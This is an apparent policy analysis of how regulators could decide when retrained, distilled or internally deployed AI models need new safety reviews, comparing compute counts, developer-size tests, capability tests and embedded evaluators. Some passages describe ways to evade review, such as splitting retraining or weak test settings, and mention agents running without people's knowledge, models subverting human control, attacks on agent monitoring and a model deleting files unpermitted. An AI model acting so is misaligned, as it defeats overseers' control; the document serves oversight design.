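Suppose a developer internally uses a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has had a full safety review. Each month, the developer retrains it and adds 4% to its total compute. One possible rule requires a new review if any single change adds more than 5%. Another requires one when total compute has grown by more than 15% since the last reviewed version.

| Month | Total compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Increase since previous version | Increase since last reviewed version |
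|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version | 2.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.08 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 4% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 2.34 | 4% | 17.0% (review) |
| 5 | 2.43 | 4% | 4.0% |

The 5% rule never requires a review, however long the updates continue. The 15% rule requires one in months 4, 8 and 12. By month 12, the total has grown by 60%.

Counting from a fixed reference, as American device regulators do, works well here. The developer has the logs, each version descends from the one before, and no other company is involved. The developer can also predict in month 1 that it will need a review in month 4, so it can arrange one in advance.

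The new reference must be the version that reviewers examined, not the one in use when they finish. If reviewers take a month to examine the month-4 version and the month-5 version then becomes the reference, nobody ever counts the retraining between those two versions.

A rolling time window, like the 12 months that British traders use for VAT, would be a mistake, because training compute accumulates. If the 15% limit applied only to the previous 12 months, a developer could add 1.1% a month indefinitely. Total compute would grow by about 14% in any 12 months, which is within the limit, but would nearly double in five years.

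### What a distilled successor does to the count

Now suppose that in month 3 the developer uses the internal model as a teacher to train a smaller one. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer then replaces the internal model with the smaller one.

The 5% rule doesn't apply because the student is a new model with its own parameters, not a change to an existing one. The 15% rule doesn't apply either, because the student's own compute is 70% lower than that of the last reviewed version. It is also below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But if distillation saved 60% of the compute, as in the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the student would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

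Casper and colleagues would close this gap by counting all the compute the developer uses to produce the final system, including compute used for the teacher. The student's total would then be 2.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 42% more than the last reviewed version, so it would need a review. They point out that DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending a count that excludes teachers. They credit the European Commission's draft guidelines with including teachers, but the Commission's final guidelines leave them out.

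Adding the teacher's compute has drawbacks. If a developer distils ten small models from one teacher, the teacher's full compute counts toward each of them, even one that only sorts emails. A company that trains on the output of another company's model may also not know how much compute the teacher took. Casper and colleagues would let the company make a reasonable estimate, but developers rarely publish the information needed to make one.

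Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two alternatives. Regulators could review every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. Or they could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in Europe. The lower threshold would be hard to justify now that distillation is routine, because it could become the ordinary threshold for most new models. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six developed Orca, a distilled model, so many more organisations might come under the rule.

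Reviewing student models trained from large teachers is the better option, because officials need to know only that the teacher was above the threshold, not exactly how much compute it used. The rule would still need a minimum cost for student models, like the $5 million in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, to exempt the email sorter.

### Is 15% the right limit?

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the 15% figure for a narrower purpose than deciding when to repeat a review. They wanted regulators to add fine-tuning compute to a model's total only if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Counting the aggregate prevents a developer from escaping the rule by splitting its fine-tuning into rounds.

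They derived the figure from the scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. In their simplified form of the law, loss (error in predicting text) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall in loss takes about 1.144 times as much compute (0.98^(−1/0.15)). They chose 2% because they estimated from the paper's data that loss varies randomly by about 1%, and a fall twice that size makes it 95% certain that a model has improved.

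The derivation uses the smallest improvement researchers can detect, rather than the smallest that would be dangerous. If researchers could measure loss twice as precisely, the same method would give a limit of about 7%, even though the models would be no more dangerous.

The simplified law also omits a constant, which is the loss that remains however long the developer trains, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent applies only to the rest of the loss. If the constant makes up 90% of the total, which is roughly what the Chinchilla formula implies for models near 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2% fall in total loss requires a 20% fall in the part that training can reduce. That takes 0.8^(−1/0.15), or about 4.4 times as much compute. On this calculation, a developer could add far more than 15% to its training compute before the loss clearly changed.

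#### Does test loss track dangerous capability?

Loss is a reasonable guide to capability when models differ greatly in training compute. Models trained with a hundred times more compute predict text better and can usually do more, including more that is dangerous. But loss is a poor guide to the effects of a small amount of targeted retraining, because test loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose 0.1% of the test text concerns methods for making viruses more dangerous, and retraining halves the model's loss on that part. If every kind of text starts with the same loss, the average falls by only 0.05%, one fortieth of the change that Pistillo and Villalobos consider detectable.

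Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further because it rewards successful attempts at a task rather than accurate prediction of ordinary text. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, the 15% rule would have missed one of the largest recent jumps in mathematical and scientific ability.

The rule is still useful for deciding which retraining is too small to count. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. No regulator could track them all, and most of their makers spent very little. If training a 10²⁶ FLOP model costs $100 million, retraining it with 15% as much compute would cost about $15 million, which only a large organisation could afford.

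However, there is little reason to exclude any compute when a company retrains its own model. The company already has the logs, and the EU counts its compute from the beginning. The 15% figure makes more sense for downstream modifiers, or as a limit on growth since the last review, than for deciding whether a developer has first crossed a threshold.

Neither the derivation nor the evidence on capability makes 15% clearly better than 10% or 20%, but a developer and an inspector with the same logs would usually agree on whether retraining had exceeded the limit. A rule for repeating reviews should therefore require one when a model exceeds either a compute limit of about this size or a threshold on a capability test. Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost. A cost limit would cover a developer that uses almost no compute but pays experts to write a small,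 valuable set of training examples.

### Triggers that companies have tried

AI companies have faced the same choice in their own safety policies. Anthropic originally promised to test models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and every three months to monitor gains from fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes this wording. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

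Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of operations. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performs as well as the earlier one would have with four times the training compute. This is closer to what regulators care about than raw compute, but someone has to estimate it from test results. Anthropic said that how best to do this is an open research question.

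In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that its latest tests had finished three days late because staff were improving them, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. This is a fair reason, but the change also let six months of fine-tuning, rather than three, accumulate between tests.

Anthropic's 2025 policy compared each model with a fixed reference, the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. A model needed a new assessment if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The company used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no better way to measure the effect.

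In the monthly example, the six-month limit would require an assessment long before the fourfold test would. If effective compute also grew by 4% a month, it would take 36 months to quadruple, and after six months it would have grown by only about 27%. The 15% rule would require an assessment sooner, but the six-month limit would also cover six months of reinforcement learning that used hardly any compute.

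*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the policy because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. The post called for a firm duty to do an assessment at least every six months. The same employee disputed this reading in the comments, but a law would need the firmer wording, because officials can verify that a company met a deadline much more easily than that it checked "routinely".

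Anthropic has since dropped both triggers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of recognising that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

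Small improvements can still add up under this policy, because Anthropic compares a new model with models it has already analysed. But the policy sets no number for "significantly", and the company decides when a model qualifies. An analysis in a system card also counts, so each release with a suitable card can become a new reference, even if the analysis was less thorough than a full Risk Report.

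Other policies are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of zero for the frequency of its evaluations. The company promises to repeat evaluations before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities" but doesn't specify a time interval or a measure of change. The review recommends using both a fixed period and a relative increase in effective compute.

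*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a similar view among experts on risk modelling, who estimate how likely AI is to cause particular harms. Participants at a workshop generally agreed that new evidence should prompt them to update their estimates, and that updating only on a fixed schedule could mean too few updates in periods of rapid change and wasted work in quiet ones. Safety reviews on a fixed schedule have the same problem. In the monthly example, a sensible rule would require a review after 15% more compute, a marked rise in a dangerous-capability score or six months of changes, whichever came first. If nothing had changed, the developer could just report that.

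### Retraining by several companies

Tax rules on related companies transfer to AI with few changes, because ownership and control leave records. If three subsidiaries of one company retrain the same model in turn, a regulator can add up their compute, just as tax officials add up the sales of a controlled group. Casper and colleagues would also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, even if neither owns the other. Their definition would not cover companies that cooperate without an agreement.

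Unrelated companies are harder to deal with because they may build on one another's models without a common plan, so a test of control would not link them. Regulators could instead count the compute already used to train a model toward the modifier's total, much as the buyer of a British business inherits the seller's sales for VAT. A company that added 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to someone else's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model would then need a review in Europe. For this to work, the original developer would have to tell modifiers the model's total.

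Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind openly available models. They argue that records for such models are often inconsistent, and that anyone can already use the models, which makes them a baseline that takes no effort to reach. This is a good argument for not blaming someone who modifies a model for dangers that already existed. But excluding that compute would reopen the gap, because the count for the company in the example would start from zero if the base model was open.

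One proposed safeguard would let regulators count anything the developer itself had released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and continue training it, and the earlier work would not count toward the threshold. A developer could still get around the safeguard by waiting seven months, so a rule that always counted a developer's own earlier work would be safer.

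#### When purpose matters

Rules that treat a series of planned steps as one would add little for a single developer if regulators already count all its retraining. They would also be hard to apply. American tax courts combine steps when one would be pointless without the others, but most rounds of retraining produce a version worth using, so a developer could usually defend each round separately. The courts took about a decade to resolve the McDonald's cases, and an AI model would probably be out of use long before a similar case ended.

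These rules would help when one company stops a training run just below the threshold and a formally independent company finishes it. A single training plan, a contract to hand over the parameters or a shared engineering team would show that the two runs belonged together. Officials could use such evidence without having to prove why the companies divided the work.

A general anti-avoidance rule could deal with schemes that nobody foresaw, such as publishing synthetic data mainly to remove its compute from the count. It would be poor at detecting gradual change, because it depends on the developer's purpose and most retraining has an ordinary commercial purpose. The most useful remedy would be to add the missing compute back to the count and require the review, with fines only for deliberate concealment. Very few companies train models this large, so an expert panel like the one that advises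 British tax officials could probably handle the cases.

All these rules depend on good records. Casper and colleagues recommend a report that lists each activity, its purpose, compute and cost, and any open resources the developer used. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to keep auditable logs of changes, evaluations and incidents. Together, these would let an inspector reconstruct how a model developed, including copies that different teams had trained separately. Competitors and spies would want such a detailed account of the developer's methods, so officials would need secure ways to examine it.

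### Permission in advance and exemptions that end

A change plan approved in advance, like those for medical software, best meets the need for speed because one decision covers many versions. For the internal model in the example, a six-month plan might allow monthly retraining on the company's own code, using up to 30% more compute in total. It could forbid new tools and require the developer to stop if the model's score on biological or cyber tests rose by more than a set amount.

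The plan would need tests that the developer repeats on every version. *RADE* (2026) proposes running each update on a persistent set of requests as well as a fresh set, and calculating a simple measure of drift:

drift = share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes

The outcome might be an answer, a refusal, a referral to a person or an action. Drift shows inspectors which requests to look at, but it is not necessarily bad, since an update may correct earlier mistakes.

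*RADE* compares each version with the one before it, which would recreate the problem of a resetting reference. If each of ten updates changed the outcome on a different 1% of requests, every comparison would show a drift of 1%, even though the total drift from the reviewed version would be 10%. A change plan should therefore compare each new version with the reviewed one. *RADE* acknowledges that its measure also misses changes in what an answer contains. If a model answers a question about a toxin vaguely one month and accurately the next, the measure counts both as answers, so the developer also needs to score the content.

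A plan should allow less change when a model is close to a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could set a limit lower than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Even a strict plan will miss an ability that nobody thought to test, so every plan should expire after a fixed period.

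The American air pollution rule on relaxing a limit would suit models that are exempt because of restrictions on their use. Suppose a developer avoids a review by promising in writing that only 20 researchers will use a model, on an isolated network, and that the model won't write production code. If the developer later lifts any of these restrictions, reviewers would examine the whole model, including all retraining since the promise. Reviewers can check such conditions fairly well using network and access logs.

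#### When does internal use become deployment?

Treating extensive internal use as deployment would remove the advantage of keeping a powerful model in-house. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and wants regulators to be able to block either step. The proposal would still need a rule for when a retrained model counts as new.

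It would also need a definition of internal deployment that doesn't depend on the company's own description. The limit on total running computation that Kwon and Casper mention could distinguish many of the clear cases. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Twenty researchers who each use 100,000 tokens a day would need more than 300 years to reach a limit of 10²³ FLOP. A thousand automated agents that each produce 50 tokens a second around the clock would reach it in about 58 days.

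That is still a long time for a dangerous model to run, so a computation limit should not be the only test. Anthropic's current policy also requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A law could build on this by requiring a review as soon as that kind of use begins and applying the computation limit to everything else. Contained experiments could remain exempt under written restrictions.

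### Would repeated reviews delay safety fixes?

The most serious objection to counting every change is that it could keep a faulty model in use. Suppose the developer in the monthly example finds in month 4 that its model sometimes deletes files without permission. Retraining can fix this, but the fixed version is more than 15% beyond the last reviewed one, so it needs a review. If the review takes a month, employees must either work with the faulty version or stop using the model during that time.

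Developers can make many repairs without retraining the main model. Anthropic's 2024 plans for responding to jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) included retraining the separate filters that screen requests and answers. If a fix was not ready, the company could change the model's standing instructions. The interim measures in Anthropic's 2025 policy included blocking some answers, switching to a less capable model for certain subjects and making automated monitoring more sensitive. None of these adds to the main model's training compute, so a compute rule would not delay them. They work better against misuse by outsiders than against faults in the model's own behavior, such as deleting files.

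For faults that do need retraining, a notify-after rule would let the developer use the repaired version immediately and tell the reviewer within a few days. The developer would have to send its test results and keep the old version available in case the repair caused new problems. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models is a precedent for reporting after use has begun, but 30 days is too long for a model that changes every month, because the next version would be in use before the report arrived.

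A fast-track review would work better if a repair might also affect dangerous capabilities. Reviewers would examine only the change and its likely side effects, perhaps within a week, and the full review would follow later. The reviewers would need to know the model already and have access to it. The American testing centre, with its budget of $10 million, probably could not provide such reviewers for every developer.

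Developers could abuse either option by describing ordinary upgrades as repairs. Casper and colleagues face the same problem because they would not count compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as compute for training a model to refuse criminal requests. They warn about "safetywashing", or presenting capabilities work as safety work, and would require an auditable explanation of why each excluded activity did not make the model more capable.

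A safer rule would count the compute used for repairs but let developers release them without delay. In the monthly example, a repair that used 0.5% of the model's compute would bring the next full review forward by only about four days, so the developer would have little reason to postpone the repair. A repaired version that scored noticeably higher than the reviewed one on dangerous-capability tests would lose this special treatment. A developer that repeatedly labelled upgrades as repairs could lose the right to notify only after release.

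### Which parts transfer?

The table applies the four conditions to each design. Most designs need a record of lineage that regulators do not yet require AI developers to keep.

| Design | What transfers | What needs changing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count from a fixed reference | A running total since the last reviewed version | Include teachers in the lineage and add a capability test | Compute as the only measure, because of distillation and reinforcement learning |
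| Time windows | A maximum interval between reviews | Start the interval at the last review, and also require a review after large changes | A rolling window that drops old compute |
| Aggregation of related developers | Ownership and control tests for corporate groups | Pass the base model's total on to unrelated modifiers | Control tests for companies that merely build on one another's models |
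| Joining planned steps | Treating a divided training run as one run | Rely on contracts, training plans and shared staff | Routine use, because most rounds are worthwhile alone and courts are slow |
| General anti-avoidance rule | A reserve power against unforeseen schemes | Restore the missing compute and require a review | Finding gradual change that has an ordinary purpose |
| Change plans approved in advance | One decision that covers many routine updates | Compare each version with the reviewed one, and set an expiry date | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
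| Loss of exemption on relaxing a limit | Review of the whole model once a restriction ends | Use restrictions that logs can confirm | Models that never had a written restriction |
| Extensive internal use as deployment | The same review for heavy internal use as for release | Define "extensive" by computation and type of work | A separate decision on every internal version |

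## Should review attach to the model at all?

Most of the designs in the previous section depend on measuring how much a model has changed since its last review. Some critics of compute thresholds would avoid that measurement. They would instead base duties on the developer's size or on what tests show a model can do, or place reviewers inside the company for months at a time. Defenders of compute thresholds answer that regulators still need an inexpensive way to decide where to look first.

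### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable metric at present for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because developers can measure it early in a model's life and outsiders can verify it. They would use evaluations and risk assessments, not compute alone, to decide which safeguards a model needs. They would also have regulators update the threshold and add other metrics as the technology changes.

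Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published the month after Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, describes a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and officials would restrict a model only on the basis of the results. If a whole generation of models proved harmless, officials would raise the threshold. Without any filter, every new model would need expensive tests, which would ruin many start-ups, according to the article. Officials could filter by number of users instead, but they would not know that number until after release.

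These arguments are stronger for new models than for retrained ones. A figure measured early leaves out later reinforcement learning, which may improve the model most. Outsiders also need logs or cloud providers' records to verify the figure.

Raising the threshold creates another gap. Suppose officials found models of about 10²⁶ FLOP harmless and raised the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶. A developer could then retrain one of those models, almost tripling its total compute, without another test. Officials would need a separate rule for models they had already reviewed, such as one based on the total compute added since the last review.

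### The case for dropping compute thresholds

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite several critics of compute thresholds, including Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who considers compute a poor proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but point out that no research had shown models above 10²⁶ FLOP to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe.

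Dean Ball had earlier made an economic objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Companies generally want to grow, which weakens their incentive to stay below a threshold based on size, such as those in banking law. But compute is a cost that developers already try to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball argued that if officials kept raising the threshold, smaller companies would soon reach the same capability without review, and if they left it unchanged, they would end up supervising much of the industry.

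One of Ball's examples applies directly to retraining. The Japanese company Sakana AI used very little compute to merge existing open models into one that did better on benchmarks than either of the originals. A rule that counted only the compute used for merging would miss nearly all the compute behind the result. The European method, which adds the compute used to train the original models, would capture more of it if officials knew which models the developer had used.

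Ball shows that a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, but not that it is useless in the meantime. He himself would have allowed reporting requirements for models that use the most compute.

#### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI's first reasoning models strengthened the objection. o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many larger models in programming and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think S.B. 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

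They also list questions that a legal definition of training compute would have to answer. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient architecture, does a new model with that architecture come under the law regardless of its own compute? States could answer differently, so a model might need a review in one state but not in another.

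What counts toward the threshold affects how easily developers can avoid it. Casper and colleagues argue that leaving out repeated work and discarded branches would let developers hide substantial parts of the development process. The European guidelines do leave out failed experiments.

Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning, and perhaps computation at the time of use, toward the threshold, or covering any model as capable as those above it. The article calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge", and that idea works only if somebody tests the models below the threshold. Caputo would instead rely on more transparency and on any new technical bottlenecks that give regulators a point of control.

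### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company's size should decide whether the law applies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House's science office. He now works, according to Ziosi, at OpenAI, which the proposal would cover.

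Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. An AI model that a company keeps changing and runs on its own servers is more like the bank's product. The banking comparison fits open models less well, because the developer loses control of them at release.

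A covered developer might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in models it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

This prevents most attempts to avoid review by exploiting distinctions between model versions. The developer gains nothing by calling a retrained model an update, replacing it with a distilled one or keeping the best version in-house, because the same report must cover all of them. The developer could still present one large upgrade as a series of minor decisions, but only until the next report.

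Supervising the company also covers dangers that tests of a single model would miss. For example, an insider might sabotage safety systems, or a capable agent might obtain dangerous biological data from a weaker model. But the proposal specifies only which companies would be supervised. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether those companies should merely publish reports or face inspections as strict as those for nuclear plants.

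#### Which developers remain outside?

A developer could try to divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat businesses under common control as one, and that an artificial split would be obvious in such a small industry. California's revenue test already includes affiliates.

The calendar year is easier to exploit. A company that spent $900 million from July to December and another $900 million from January to June of the next year, with little spending before or after, would stay below $1 billion in both years. A rolling 12-month total, like the one used for British VAT, would prevent this.

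A developer might also stop being covered after building a powerful model. If it spent $3 billion one year and $300 million a year on retraining after that, the sample wording would cover it for only one more year. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping a company's duties in force for as long as it runs or retrains a model it built while covered.

Smaller companies are the hardest problem. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about $70 million for a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could in principle pay for ten such runs and spend another $300 million on other research before its spending reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if very dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from AI misuse.

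Revenue is a worse test than spending for finding these companies. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, and a model used only for internal research may never earn any. State laws still use revenue to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft Great American AI Act would go further and add a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" themselves.

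### Anthropic's federal proposal

The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that build models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the framework would cover.

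The spending test would cover the laboratory with rich investors and no product. But a developer has duties only if it meets both the compute test and one of the size tests, so a large company that kept every model below 10²⁵ FLOP through distillation and reinforcement learning would have none, however capable its models became. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and says a capability threshold may make sense later. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

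Retraining does little to help a covered developer avoid review, because the developer must publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. A distilled model below 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore still appear in the report.

The rule for system cards is weaker. A developer would need a new card when it released a covered model "materially more capable" than any it had deployed before, or one with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Each release raises the level the next must exceed, so a series of slightly better models might never need a card. The risk report partly makes up for this, because it must assess the overall danger as well as recent changes.

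Covered developers would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic worries that companies would choose lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. According to Baker Botts, evaluators under the draft bill would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks to it within 72 hours.

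The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In its June framework, Anthropic said Congress should do this only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. Whether the bill meets that condition is debatable, because the framework left open several ways to block a dangerous model and the bill uses a narrow one.

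### Using measured capability

A law could also require a review once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's testing centre define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks and keep that definition up to date. It notes that EU law already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

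Developers could not get around a fixed capability threshold by retraining a model in small steps. If review were required once a model could complete half the tasks in a test of hacking skill, a model that reached that score through ten small improvements would need review just like one that reached it through a single large improvement. A threshold tied to the most advanced models is less reliable, because if those models were also improving, a retrained model could become much more dangerous while staying just as far behind them.

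Someone still has to decide when to test. If the law required tests only for new models, a developer could again avoid them by calling its retrained model an update. Requiring tests for every version would make developers pay to test harmless models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to investigate dangerous abilities, because discovering one would bring new duties. A duty to run specified tests on a fixed schedule would weaken that incentive.

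#### Testing a model at less than its best

The result also depends on how the developer sets up the test. A reasoning model usually does better with more time to think. A developer might give it short time limits, no tools and one attempt at each task, report a score below the threshold, and then sell the same model with none of those restrictions. Poor test settings can result from carelessness, as in the 2024 tests in which Anthropic left out basic prompting techniques. A capability law would therefore have to require test settings at least as favourable as any the developer uses itself or offers to customers. It would also have to require that tests for misuse use a version of the model without safeguards.

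Even careful tests may reveal little about ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results informative about other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused is an example. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not detected.

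Tests also become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work. Anthropic therefore judged whether the model could automate research mainly from a survey of 16 employees. A survey may be the best evidence available, but a legal duty could hardly depend on the opinions of 16 employees of the regulated company.

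### Reviewers inside the company

An evaluator who stays inside the company does not have to wait for a new model. METR tried part of this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the participating developers rather than particular models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone had released anything. METR examined whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to keep running without people's knowledge or permission.

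In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

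#### What Anthropic has allowed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

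Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, although Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough. The restriction on architecture could affect a count of retraining, because without the number of parameters evaluators could not use the usual formula for training compute. They would have to rely on hardware records or the company's own figure.

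SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded reviewers to have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

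#### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November. Their work is narrower and temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

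METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That is a reasonable place to start, but it would leave out a long series of smaller runs, which might change a model gradually.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo's team may interview. Apollo can at least explain publicly how such limits affect its conclusions.

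These criticisms matter because outsiders have found problems when they had enough time. METR reports that one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

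#### Could a company still hide gradual retraining?

An evaluator with full access could follow a model from one version to the next, see every retraining run and question the developer's claim that a change was minor. Splitting retraining into small steps would then give the developer no advantage. To avoid scrutiny, the developer would have to withhold information or narrow the evaluator's task.

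While access is voluntary, developers can seek control over what reviewers publish or refuse testing before release. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in early October, though Anthropic disputes that this describes all its talks and soon gave METR more freedom. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A law could set minimum terms for access. Lawfare describes another option, a government-supervised industry body with binding rules for all frontier developers. Officials have been considering such a body, but critics fear that the industry would capture it.

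### How much work would each approach take?

Suppose ten developers each put a new internal version into use every month. Reviewing every version would take 120 reviews a year, while reviewing a report from each developer every six months would take 20. Each report would cover more models and take longer to examine, but the number of reviews would not rise if the developers began to retrain daily.

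Embedding six evaluators at each of ten companies would take 60 people. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $18 million a year, nearly twice the budget of the American testing centre. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, six evaluators would cost $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of that spending. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle for large developers than the risk of leaks and the shortage of people with the right skills.

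| Approach | Work for developers | Work for reviewers | How retraining could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | Keep logs; test models above the line | Check logs and test results | Large gains from little compute |
| Size of the developer | Regular reports on all important models | Few companies, but broad reports | Company stays below the spending or revenue line |
| Measured capability | Repeated tests, costly for small companies | Check test settings and replace outdated tests | Infrequent tests or weak settings |
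| Embedded evaluators | Office space, staff time and protection of secrets | Several specialists at each company | Narrow scope or withheld information |

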